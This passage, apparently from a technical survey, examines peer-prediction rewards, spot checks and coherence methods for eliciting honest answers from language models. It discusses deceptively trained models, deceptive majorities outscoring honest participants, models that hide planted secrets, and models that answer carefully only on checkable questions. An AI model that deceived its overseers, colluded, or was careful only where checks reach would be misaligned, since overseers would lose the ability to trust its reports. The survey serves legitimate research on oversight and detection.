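An overseer can subtract a shared mistake if it can reproduce the mistake. In the bridge example, an overseer who distrusts the sensor can add its reading to O, and A then earns nothing for repeating it. But the overseer's copy of the reading must be accurate. If it is wrong one time in ten, A still earns 0.47 bits, almost half of the original reward.

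*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find crowd workers who copy their answers from a language model. Copied answers agree with each other, so ordinary peer prediction can reward them. The overseer therefore asks a model the same questions and groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, workers earn Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, which is their agreement with a peer minus the agreement expected by chance.

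Suppose workers compare pairs of chatbot responses, and GPT-4 chooses the left response in one group of pairs. Two careful workers each choose left 70% of the time. They both choose left on 60% of the pairs and both choose right on 20%, so they agree on 80%. They would agree on 58% by chance, so each earns the difference, 0.22, on average. A worker who copies GPT-4 always chooses left in this group. The copier agrees with a careful worker 70% of the time, whether they judge the same pair or different pairs, and so earns zero. Two copiers always agree, even on different pairs, so they also earn zero.

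A model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so the overseer's copy of its answers is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues tested five models on two sets of human labels. One rated 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity, and the other recorded preferences in 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses. Subtracting one set of a model's answers did not remove all the correlation between its other answers. But when the overseer used the same model as the copiers, human workers' answers still had more in common with each other than with the model's after the subtraction. That is enough to make honest work a better choice than copying some or all answers from the model. It doesn't rule out subtler strategies, such as working out an answer and then blending it with the model's.

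To test detection, they replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated workers who copied GPT-4, and added others who answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. The table shows how often a genuine worker scored higher than a cheat, with the 10th percentile across trials in brackets.

| Labels | Ordinary payment | Model's answers subtracted | Only agreement that contradicts the model |
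|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 84% (75%) | 85% (81%) | 75% (64%) |
| Offensiveness | 92% (88%) | 94% (91%) | 92% (85%) |
| Toxicity | 89% (83%) | 91% (87%) | 89% (82%) |
| Preferences | 70% (43%) | 85% (77%) | 70% (45%) |

Subtracting the model's answers helped most with preferences. Before the subtraction, GPT-4's answers had more in common with an expert's than two experts' answers had with each other. The last column shows a cruder rule, which counts agreement between workers only when they both contradict the model. It never did better than the ordinary payment on average, partly because it gives honest workers no credit when the model is right.

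These results come from simulated workers who cheated using the same model as the overseer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an overseer who doesn't know which model the workers use should calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest.

They also warn that the method could reward errors if models become much better than people at the task. If the model's answers were all correct, anything two workers had in common beyond those answers would be a mistake.

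### Reaching a lone knower

The most direct way to reward A for its knowledge of the bolt is to give B the same photograph. If both models report what the photograph shows, the conditional payment rises from 1 bit to 2. Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme meets the same need by paying enough that at least two participants make the most demanding judgment. *Information Gathering with Peers* (2017), which studies how to choose whom to ask, counts a participant without a peer as contributing nothing.

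The peer can use different evidence. If a cracked bolt changes how the bridge vibrates, B could measure the vibrations instead. The table compares these proposals with two weaker ones.

| Proposal | A earns for an honest answer about the bolt | A earns for a random answer |
|---|---|---|
| Show B the photograph | 1 bit | 0 |
| Have B measure vibrations that match the bolt's condition 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0 |
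| Let A tell B its answer, which B believes and repeats | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ask A to predict B's guess as well | No more than for a random answer | No more than for an honest answer |

If A tells B the answer, B's report is no longer an independent check. Asking A to predict B's report doesn't work either, because A can predict an uninformed guess without looking at the photograph. For example, if B always guesses that bolts are sound, A could say "cracked", correctly predict that B will disagree, and look like an expert who foresees a common mistake.

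Showing B the photograph works only if the overseer chooses the evidence. If A could choose it, A could add a random ten-digit number for both models to report, which would earn another 33 bits. A misleading photograph could also lead both models to make a new shared mistake, such as reporting a shadow as a crack.

O should also cover only what the overseer could have worked out alone. The overseer now has the photograph but can't interpret it, so if O included everything the photograph shows, the models would earn nothing for interpreting it. Lu and colleagues make a similar choice when they subtract only a paper's abstract, even though the conference's editors have the whole paper.

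Sharing evidence doesn't help if A's advantage is a skill. If only A can recognise a crack in the photograph, B will have nothing useful to report after seeing the photograph. The overseer then needs another model with the same skill, a different kind of evidence about the bolt, or an inspection of the bolt itself.

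## Training language models on peer-prediction scores

People who know an answer can often predict what others will say, as the informed voters did on the Philadelphia question. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The right answer is 4, not the obvious 3 (the ratio of the radii), because travelling around a circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but people who say 3 are unlikely to expect anyone to say 4. An overseer who can't solve the puzzle could therefore trust the person who predicts others' answers better than the others predict theirs.

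Rewarding people directly for predicting others while being hard to predict themselves would fail. If Alice earns one reward for predicting Bob's answer and another when he fails to predict hers, she can predict his as well as possible and then answer the puzzle with a random number. Participants would give contrarian answers just to earn the reward. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask participants only for their answers and have a separate model, the expert, make the predictions.

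### From answers to training pairs

All the participants answer a question and give their reasoning. As in ordinary peer prediction, each answer's score is how much it raises the log probability of a peer's answer. Here, the probability is the one an expert assigns to the peer's exact text. The method adds up these scores over all the other participants and experts.

The expert's prompt presents the two participants as students named Alice and Bob and includes their answers to three earlier questions, so the expert can learn each participant's habits. If the expert learns that Bob always says yes, it will predict his "yes" with or without Alice's answer, and Alice will earn little for matching him.

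The score covers the whole text, and Qiu and colleagues note that the reasoning dominates the score because it makes up most of the words. An answer can therefore score well by helping the expert predict a peer's reasoning, even if the two reach different conclusions.

For training, the method pairs the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest-scoring one and applies direct preference optimization, or DPO. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model for reference. It then adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it is in the frozen copy. The loss that training reduces is

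−ln σ(β[ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π is the probability the model gives an answer and π₀ is the probability the frozen copy gives it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. At the start, the model and its copy are identical and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63.

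DPO uses only which of two reports scored higher, not by how much, and this can undo the incentive to be honest. In Miller and colleagues' product example, a displeased rater thinks the next rater has a 54% chance of being pleased. The false report "pleased" scores higher if the next rater is pleased, and the honest report scores higher, by a larger margin, if the next rater is displeased. Honesty therefore has the better average score, but the false report would win 54% of comparisons. If reports were scored against three raters instead of one, the honest report would still win only about 46% of comparisons. With a very large number of raters, it would win 79%.

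### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems, both about expected scores rather than rankings. The first assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Under that assumption, honest answers from the participants and honest probabilities from the experts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The scheme gives experts a reason to be honest by rewarding their predictions with a log score, but the experiments did not train the experts on that score.

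The second theorem allows different priors, as long as participants' and experts' priors are independent draws from the same population. It also limits how much the priors can vary. One constant, I₀, bounds how strongly any two participants' answers can be related under any of the priors, and another, L₀, bounds how far two priors can differ in the log probability they give an answer. If the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

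(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

then, with probability 1 − δ, no one can gain more than ε by being dishonest while the others are honest. Here |A| is the number of possible answers. The proof uses a slight variant of the score, which averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

For questions with four options, I₀ = L₀ = 1, a tolerance of 0.1 nats and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The training test used four participants and one expert. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far fewer models, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

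Qiu and colleagues also hope that a large and varied group will make collusion harder and encourage someone like Alice, who alone knows something, to speak up, because she could never be sure that she was the only one who knew it. They describe both remedies as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Recovering accuracy after deceptive training

For the training test, Qiu and colleagues gathered 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine, law and common knowledge. They rewrote the questions to require free-text answers and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers instructed one copy to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth the size of the participants.

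The researchers first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, they built other training pairs by having a judge model rate each answer directly. Peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert restored more accuracy than these ratings did, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

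The same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score might work for evaluating ordinary models, since these already behave much as the reward encourages. But the small effect also limits what the test shows about hidden knowledge. The deceptively trained model probably still held many of the right answers, so in one sense the reward drew out knowledge that its answers had concealed. However, three of the four participants were honest copies of the original model, and an overseer could have learned the same things by asking them.

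If the reward had drawn out knowledge that the original model had but did not normally express, that model should have become more accurate too. The model may have had little such knowledge, or the participants may never have produced answers that revealed it, since DPO can only favour an answer that some participant has given. A more demanding test would give a minority of participants evidence that the rest lack and measure whether training favours answers based on that evidence.

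### Small experts and larger participants

Qiu and colleagues also used the score to evaluate models without training them. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B as the expert, larger Llama models tended to score higher, across sizes of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

To test whether the score could expose deception, the researchers gave the participants, which were copies of the same model, either honest or deceptive instructions and measured how well the scores predicted which copies were honest. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion. As the participants grew larger relative to the expert, the scores became better at predicting honesty, which the researchers call inverse scaling, while a judge's direct ratings became worse. When deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, its ratings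 predicted honesty less well than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

Qiu and colleagues explain this with a courtroom analogy. The expert is a juror, the participant whose answer it predicts is a defendant, and the participant it scores is an informant. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out most of the defendant's answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A much weaker juror has to rely on the testimony, so honest testimony greatly improves the juror's prediction and deceptive testimony greatly worsens it. This widens the gap between the scores of honest and deceptive informants.

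The score might favour honest answers only because they resemble one another and outnumber the deceptive ones. To test this, the researchers used participants from different model families, and the inverse scaling trend remained. It also remained with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and with a deceptive participant that had learned from ordinary RLHF, rather than from instructions, to mislead people.

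A further comparison, using six experts and six participant models, gives less clear-cut results. The table shows how often an honest copy outscored a deceptive copy of the same model.

| Expert | Average over six participant models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 360 million parameters | 70% | 54% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 73% | 67% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 72% | 58% | 79% |
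| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 58% | 44% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74% | 66% | 81% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 62% | 53% | 67% |

One of the two largest experts had the highest average here, so smaller experts were not reliably better. Participant size had a more consistent effect. Averaged over the experts, the honest copy won 61% of the time for the smallest participant model, 65% for the next smallest, and 70 or 71% for each of the other four. Even with the best experts, the deceptive copy won about a quarter of the time, so training pairs built from such scores would contain many mistakes.

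### Honest answers and correct answers

Because an honest model can still be wrong, Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the scores of individual answers correlated with their correctness, using four participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation of peer prediction with correctness | Correlation of direct ratings with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
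| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct ratings with the three smallest models and worse with the three largest. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones.

The statistical artifact that Qiu and colleagues blame for the low correlations explains only a small part of the shortfall. A score that can take any value never correlates perfectly with a yes-or-no outcome, but if scores followed a bell curve and half the answers were correct, a score that separated right from wrong perfectly would still have a correlation of about 0.80. The artifact also can't make a useful score's correlation negative. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores form bell curves of the same width.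 A right answer then outscores a wrong one about 61% of the time at a correlation of 0.19, but only 41% of the time at −0.16. An overseer who used the largest expert to build training pairs could therefore reinforce more errors than correct answers.

The correlations are higher for averages over whole subjects. Across all subjects, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.50, and it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.75 in physics. It was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Some of the positive correlation could be because certain subjects are both easier for models and more predictable. But when one model outscored another in a subject, it also tended to be more accurate there, which the subject's difficulty can't explain.

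Subject averages are useful for comparing models, but DPO requires knowing which of two answers to the same question is better. Averaging removes much of the noise that affects individual answers, so a high correlation in mathematics doesn't show that the right solution to a given problem usually scores higher.

Resistance to deception also tended to be higher in scientific and technical subjects. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may start from more similar priors in those subjects, which would bring them closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions. Shared misconceptions may also explain the negative result in general knowledge, because a common mistake predicts peers' answers better than a little-known truth does.

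### Deceptive majorities

Both theorems consider one participant who deceives while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four Llama-3.1-8B participants with one, two or three deceivers. With Mistral-7B as the expert, the honest participants scored higher when there was one deceiver, but the deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With the 360-million-parameter SmolLM as the expert, the honest participants still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three.

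With the smaller expert, the researchers also calculated what each participant would have scored if it had switched between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. Honesty scored better overall by this measure, even in a group with three deceivers.

That is encouraging if participants choose their strategies to maximise their own scores. But DPO compares the actual answers of different participants. If deceivers outscore honest participants, as they did with Mistral-7B, their answers become the preferred ones and training makes the model more deceptive. The training test avoided this problem because only one of its four participants was deceptive. An overseer who doesn't know how many participants are honest can't rely on deceivers being so few.

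### When the update works against the score

The effect of a peer-prediction score depends on how training uses it. In a later paper, *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered mathematics problems in turn. Each model saw the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the group's. An earlier answer's score, r, was the amount by which it raised its own model's log probability of the group's answer. Each model then trained on its own answer with a weight of σ(−r/3), so answers with higher scores received less weight. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems.

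As published, the formula for this weighting most strongly reinforces the answers that fit the group's answer worst, although Feng and colleagues say it makes larger corrections to them. An answer that raises the log probability of the group's answer by 3 nats gets a weight of 0.27, and one that lowers it by 3 nats gets 0.73. In both cases, the update makes the model more likely to repeat its own answer.

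It is therefore unclear why accuracy rose. Feng and colleagues report that neither ordinary self-training nor training on majority answers explains the improvement. They trained the models on the test questions, without the answers, and leave tests on new questions to future work.

### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different payment and leaves the models' weights unchanged. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The scheme then adjusts the probabilities of each judge's verdicts according to that judge's payments.

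To pay a pair of judges, the scheme divides the questions into two sets and computes for each set

(number both call correct × number both call incorrect) − (number only the first calls correct × number only the second calls correct)

This is the determinant of the two-by-two table of their verdicts. The payment is the product of the results for the two sets.

If both judges approve everything, the payment is zero because neither ever says "incorrect". In the earlier example of two participants who are each right 80% of the time, both say yes on 34% of questions, both say no on another 34%, and they disagree in each direction on 16%. With four questions in each set, the determinant averages 4 × 3 × (0.34² − 0.16²) = 1.08. The payment is the product of the two sets' determinants, so it averages 1.08², or about 1.17. If one participant answers by coin toss instead, the payment averages zero.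 This method needs only a few questions, whereas estimates of mutual information from small samples can reward coin tosses almost as much as honest answers. But a judge who reverses every verdict still earns as much as an honest one, because the determinant changes sign in both sets and the product stays the same.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with at least two judges and four questions, no strategy earns a judge a higher score than honesty, whatever the other judges do. They assume that the questions are alike, that each judge applies one strategy to all of them, and that the judges' opinions are independent once the truth is known. They justify the last assumption by noting that the judges run separately, but models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes without communicating. Chen and colleagues also prove that gradual updates lead the judges to an honest equilibrium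 if the judges stay close to a truthful policy throughout, so the proof is of little help with a judge that starts out deceptive.

The table compares accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The first column gives the highest accuracy that a majority vote of the three judges achieved with any of the comparison methods.

| Questions | Best comparison method | Best single judge before the game | Majority vote after the game |
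|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

On MMLU, the judges began with accuracies of 42%, 46% and 63%, and all three finished at 68% or 69%. Since all three ended above the strongest judge's original accuracy, they seem to have combined information that no single judge was using, although the weaker two could have gained a lot just by moving toward the strongest judge's answers. This is better evidence that the method draws out knowledge than the recovery of a deceptively trained model. The GPQA result is much weaker, because random guessing among its four options would score 25%. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on factual questions.

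### Searching for labels that predict one another

A single model can also supply labels that predict each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, begin with a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and search for the assignment of "true" and "false" that a pretrained model finds most coherent. They call the method internal coherence maximization, and it scores a set of labels as

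α × (sum of the log probability of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α is usually between 20 and 50.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally even if the score drops, to avoid getting stuck. The model then trains on the finished labels.

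Without the check for contradictions, the labels can all end up the same, like the answers of participants who always say yes. Suppose a model judges 100 comparisons between chatbot responses. If every label is "true", the model might predict each one from the others with 99% probability, for a total log probability of −1.0. If the labels are correct and the model predicts each with 80% probability, the total is −22.3, so the uninformative labels score higher. When Wen and colleagues removed the check, the labels almost always collapsed in this way on Alpaca, a set of such comparisons.

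The check uses simple rules, such as "A can't be better than B if B is better than A." Subtracting contradictions from the score may not be enough. If the 100 comparisons form 50 mirrored pairs, labelling them all "true" creates a contradiction in each pair. The formula counts each contradiction twice, so the penalty is 100. With α = 50, the advantage in predictability from this labelling adds more than 1,000 to the score. The search therefore also has to repair contradictions directly.

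The resulting labels were nearly as useful for training as correct ones. Models trained on them reached 77.0% accuracy at judging mathematics solutions and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models trained on correct labels. On Alpaca, they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model that used no human labels. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

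The clearest sign that models had information their overseers lacked comes from a different task, in which models saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the answers. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while a model trained on its own coherent labels was right about 80% of the time, as was one trained on correct labels.

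However, coherence can bring out only what a model already represents. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than chance. They had designed the test to make it fail, by choosing an arbitrary preference that nothing in the task could reveal. The result shows that the method finds concepts that are *salient* to the model, meaning ones it would readily use to sort the examples.

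In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods can work without labels because the pretrained model already contains the missing supervision. Searching for coherent answers amounts to preferring the answers with the shortest description under the model, which guards against fitting accidental patterns in a small set of labelled examples. The guarantee they prove is strongest when the model's prior is close to the process that produces the correct answers. By the same reasoning, a misconception that runs consistently through the training text could be as coherent under the model as the truth.

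Relying on salience becomes a problem when something other than truth is more salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several methods that read a model's internal states, as well as a method similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. When they added a note to mathematics problems indicating that a character agreed with one of two solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

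The methods also gave little warning when a question had no correct answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgments as to the mathematics. Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped in some cases but not reliably. The researchers could detect these failures because they had correct labels for testing. An overseer who used such a method because no labels existed might not notice that it had found agreement with a character or a political leaning instead of the truth.

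## Checking a sample of answers against the truth

An overseer who can't check every answer can often check some. In a *spot check*, the overseer compares a randomly chosen answer with the truth, or with the judgment of someone they trust, and bases the reward on the result. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes a working version for students who grade each other's assignments. Teaching assistants regrade a random selection of the assignments, then mark each student's review of them out of ten.

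### How many answers to check

In the simplest scheme, every unchecked answer earns the same fixed amount, so effort affects the reward only when the overseer checks. Let p be the probability of a check and c the cost of answering carefully. If a checked answer earns H on average when careful and L when guessed, careful work pays when

pH − c > pL, or p > c/(H − L)

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown derive this condition in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. The condition doesn't depend on what other participants do, so the scheme has no uninformative equilibrium.

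Suppose a careful answer to a yes-or-no question takes 10 cents' worth of effort and is right 90% of the time, while a guess takes no effort and is right half the time. If a correct answer earns $1 when checked, H is 0.90 and L is 0.50, so the overseer must check more than 25% of answers. Raising the reward to $5 lowers that threshold to 5%, and raising it to $50 lowers it to 0.5%.

The expected payment at the threshold is $0.225 in each case, but its standard deviation rises from $0.42 to $1.04 and then to $3.35. A training method would therefore need many more answers to tell careful work from luck. In *Deep Bayesian Trust*, Goel and Faltings (2018) compare rare checks to ticket inspections on public transport, where the fine has to be very high if inspectors rarely come. They point out that such large payments are often impractical.

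The fixed reward for unchecked answers matters as much as the check rate. Suppose a model instead earns 1 for every unchecked answer that agrees with the overseer, and 1 for every checked answer that is right. In the earlier example, the overseer has a 69% chance of being wrong when the model's document points to "false". The model would earn more on average by answering "false" only if the overseer checked more than 72% of answers. With a fixed reward for unchecked answers, any check rate above zero would be enough, because the model has already read the document.

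### Adding peer prediction to the checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that scoring the unchecked answers with peer prediction can require more checks than giving a fixed payment for them, even though a fixed payment ignores any information those answers might contain.

In the earlier essay-grading example, half the essays are good and length is unrelated to quality. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment gives two careful graders 0.18 each on average, and two who grade by length 0.50 each. If a spot check used the same payment but replaced the peer's grade with the essay's true quality, a careful grader, who is right 80% of the time, would earn an average of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 when checked. Careful reading costs the grader 0.03. One who grades by length would earn nothing on average.

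| Payment for unchecked grades | Aim | Share to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Make careful grading best, whatever others do | 10% |
| Peer prediction | Make a careful group earn more than one that grades by length | 56% |
| Peer prediction | Make a lone grader gain by reading carefully when the others grade by length | 66% |

The 56% comes from solving 0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.50(1 − p). Most of the checks are needed to cancel the reward that peer prediction offers for grading by length. If everyone already grades carefully, peer prediction can keep them doing so without any checks, since a grader who switched to length alone would earn nothing. But the overseer can't be sure that the group will start out grading carefully.

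Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that when participants share a signal of this kind that takes little effort to get, adding peer prediction never lowers the required check rate for any of the schemes they cover. Those schemes include Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment and, under a further condition, Witkowski and Parkes's version of the truth serum. The result does not cover Miller and colleagues' original method, because it requires the overseer to know the prior, or Prelec's original serum, because it requires an unlimited number of respondents.

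Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. It assumes that the size of the rewards is fixed, although an overseer can use fewer checks by attaching a larger reward to each. It also assumes that a participant's total payment is the sum of separate payments for each question, although a contest between participants can often produce the same effort with lower payments. Finally, it assumes that everyone who makes no effort sees the same signal.

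Xu and colleagues dropped these assumptions and simulated 50 workers who each answered 50 questions and competed for payments. When workers made 60% of full effort, payments based on mutual information motivated them slightly less than checking half of all answers would have. Simple payments for agreement motivated them more than checking 60% of answers would have. However, the simulated workers guessed at random when they made no effort, and they always reported what they saw, so they could not coordinate on length or on always saying yes.

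Xu and colleagues accept that the objection about low-effort shared signals could still be strong in practice. They give the example of people who judge a chatbot's answers by how authoritative they sound. The objection may be stronger for language models, whose outputs are correlated even when they are asked for random strings.

In Goel and Faltings's method, the overseer checks a few participants and then works out the accuracy of others from how often they agree with those few. Suppose checks show that one worker is right 80% of the time, and a second worker agrees with the first on 68% of questions. If their errors are independent, the second worker's accuracy a satisfies 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.68, which gives 80%. If shared mistakes raised their agreement to 74%, the same calculation would wrongly give 90%.

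### Telling new knowledge from new dissent

Checks can also show whether a reward has led a model to reveal hidden knowledge or merely to disagree for the sake of it. In this invented example, an overseer and a model answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions before and after the model is trained with a reward for adding information.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
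| Dissents from the overseer | 50 | 200 | +150 |
| Dissents that are right | 35 | 60 | +25 |
| False alarms | 15 | 140 | +125 |
| Share of dissents that are right | 70% | 30% | 17% of the extra dissents |

The number of errors found rose from 35 before training to 60 after it, but only 17% of the extra dissents were right. Adopting all the model's dissents would have given the overseer 20 more correct answers before training and 80 fewer after it. An overseer who counted only the errors found would miss this decline and see a large improvement. A reward that added one point for each right dissent and subtracted one for each wrong dissent would have discouraged the extra dissents, because together they would have lowered the total by 100 points.

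Whether the extra dissents reflect any knowledge depends on how often the overseer was wrong on the other questions. Suppose the trained model still makes its original 50 dissents. If the overseer was wrong on 100 of the 1,000 questions, 65 of those errors were among the other 950, and 150 random dissents would have found about 10 of them. The model's 150 extra dissents found 25, so they reflected some knowledge. If the overseer was wrong on 193 questions, random dissents would also have found about 25, so the model's extra dissents would be no better than chance.

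A real signal may still have been available before training. To check, the overseer can take the 200 questions where the untrained model gave the highest probability that the overseer was wrong. If the untrained model was right about 60 of those too, training only made the model disagree more often. If it was right about only 45, training also improved the model's choice of when to disagree.

The overseer can get all these figures only by checking answers, and a random tenth of the answers would include only about 5 dissents from before training and 20 from after. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies schemes in which the chance of a check depends on the report, so an overseer could check dissents more often than agreements. An overseer who checked 60 of the 150 extra dissents could estimate the share that are right to within about 7 percentage points. The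 overseer still needs to check some agreements to learn how many errors the model misses.

### Questions with no answer

An overseer can test a reward without knowing any answers by asking questions that have no answer. Nobody can have information about such questions, so a sound reward should average zero on them, whatever the participants say.

Suppose two models guess the results of coin tosses that nobody made. If each says heads 70% of the time at random, they agree on 58% of tosses, the rate expected by chance, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment averages zero. If the wording of the question nudges both models toward the same guess, they might agree on 80%. The payment then averages 0.22, the same as for the careful workers in the earlier example of copied answers, even though the tosses had no outcomes for the models to know.

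Researchers have collected several sets of unanswerable questions. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) gives examples such as who will win the 2028 US presidential election and what Singapore's biggest volcano is called. Not all such questions suit the test, because a model can have evidence about an election, and the correct response to the volcano question is that Singapore has no volcano.

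The earlier test by Canavan and colleagues, which mixed mathematics with political value judgments, was similar. If a method were equally confident about both, mathematics would account for 50% of the variation in its scores. It accounted for less than 60% with every method they tested except those that had correct labels, even though some of the methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time.

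Passing the test doesn't prove that a reward is sound, because two models with no shared habits when guessing coin tosses might still have the same misconception about medicine.

### Planted secrets

Researchers can also train a model to hold a secret, so that they know what there is to find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

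- a model that gives hints about a secret word, trained on 300 conversations
- a model that acts as if it knows the user's gender, trained on 500 examples
- a model that follows instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, trained on 43,000 examples

They first confirmed that each model could use its secret. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for.

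The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. Such techniques let the auditor find the user's gender and the encoded instructions more than 90% of the time, but worked much less well for the secret word. Reading the models' internal states helped less. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor the same kind of internal data from models that hadn't been trained on the secrets. This generally didn't help, which suggests that the useful information came from the planted secret. The exception was the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

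A planted secret can be unrealistically easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues did not mix unrelated conversations into the training data for the secret word and the user's gender. This biased the models' internal states toward the secret, and reading those states looked far more effective for the secret word than it did in the final version.

Later work has used similar tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used the same three kinds of model to test language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. *AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

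*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models, one Mistral and one Qwen. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's epicycles and slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The method takes the target model's internal activity, subtracts whatever a set of reference models can explain, much as a reward subtracts a baseline, and searches what remains. The features it found were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on text showing the planted objective as on control text. Suppressing them reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of cases to none. But the researchers trained a separate detector on examples of each objective, so the test doesn't show that the method would find an objective nobody suspected.

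These experiments tested prompts and tools for reading a model's internal states, but an overseer could test a reward in the same way. The overseer would plant a fact in only some models, then train all of them with the reward. If the reward leads models to report what they know, those with the planted fact should report it more often, and the others should not start inventing facts.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

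The main objection to relying on spot checks is that the questions an overseer can check may not represent the ones it can't. If the overseer can check any question with enough effort, as a teaching assistant can regrade any essay, a random sample represents them all. But some questions may be impossible to check. For those, p is zero in the formula above, and a careful answer gets no more reward than a guess. A model that can tell which questions are checkable has a reason to be careful only on those.

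*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this using the earlier contrast between a model that reports its own beliefs and one that simulates its evaluator. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes, because the training examples contain only faults the engineer can spot. The two models then differ only on subtler faults, which never appear in training.

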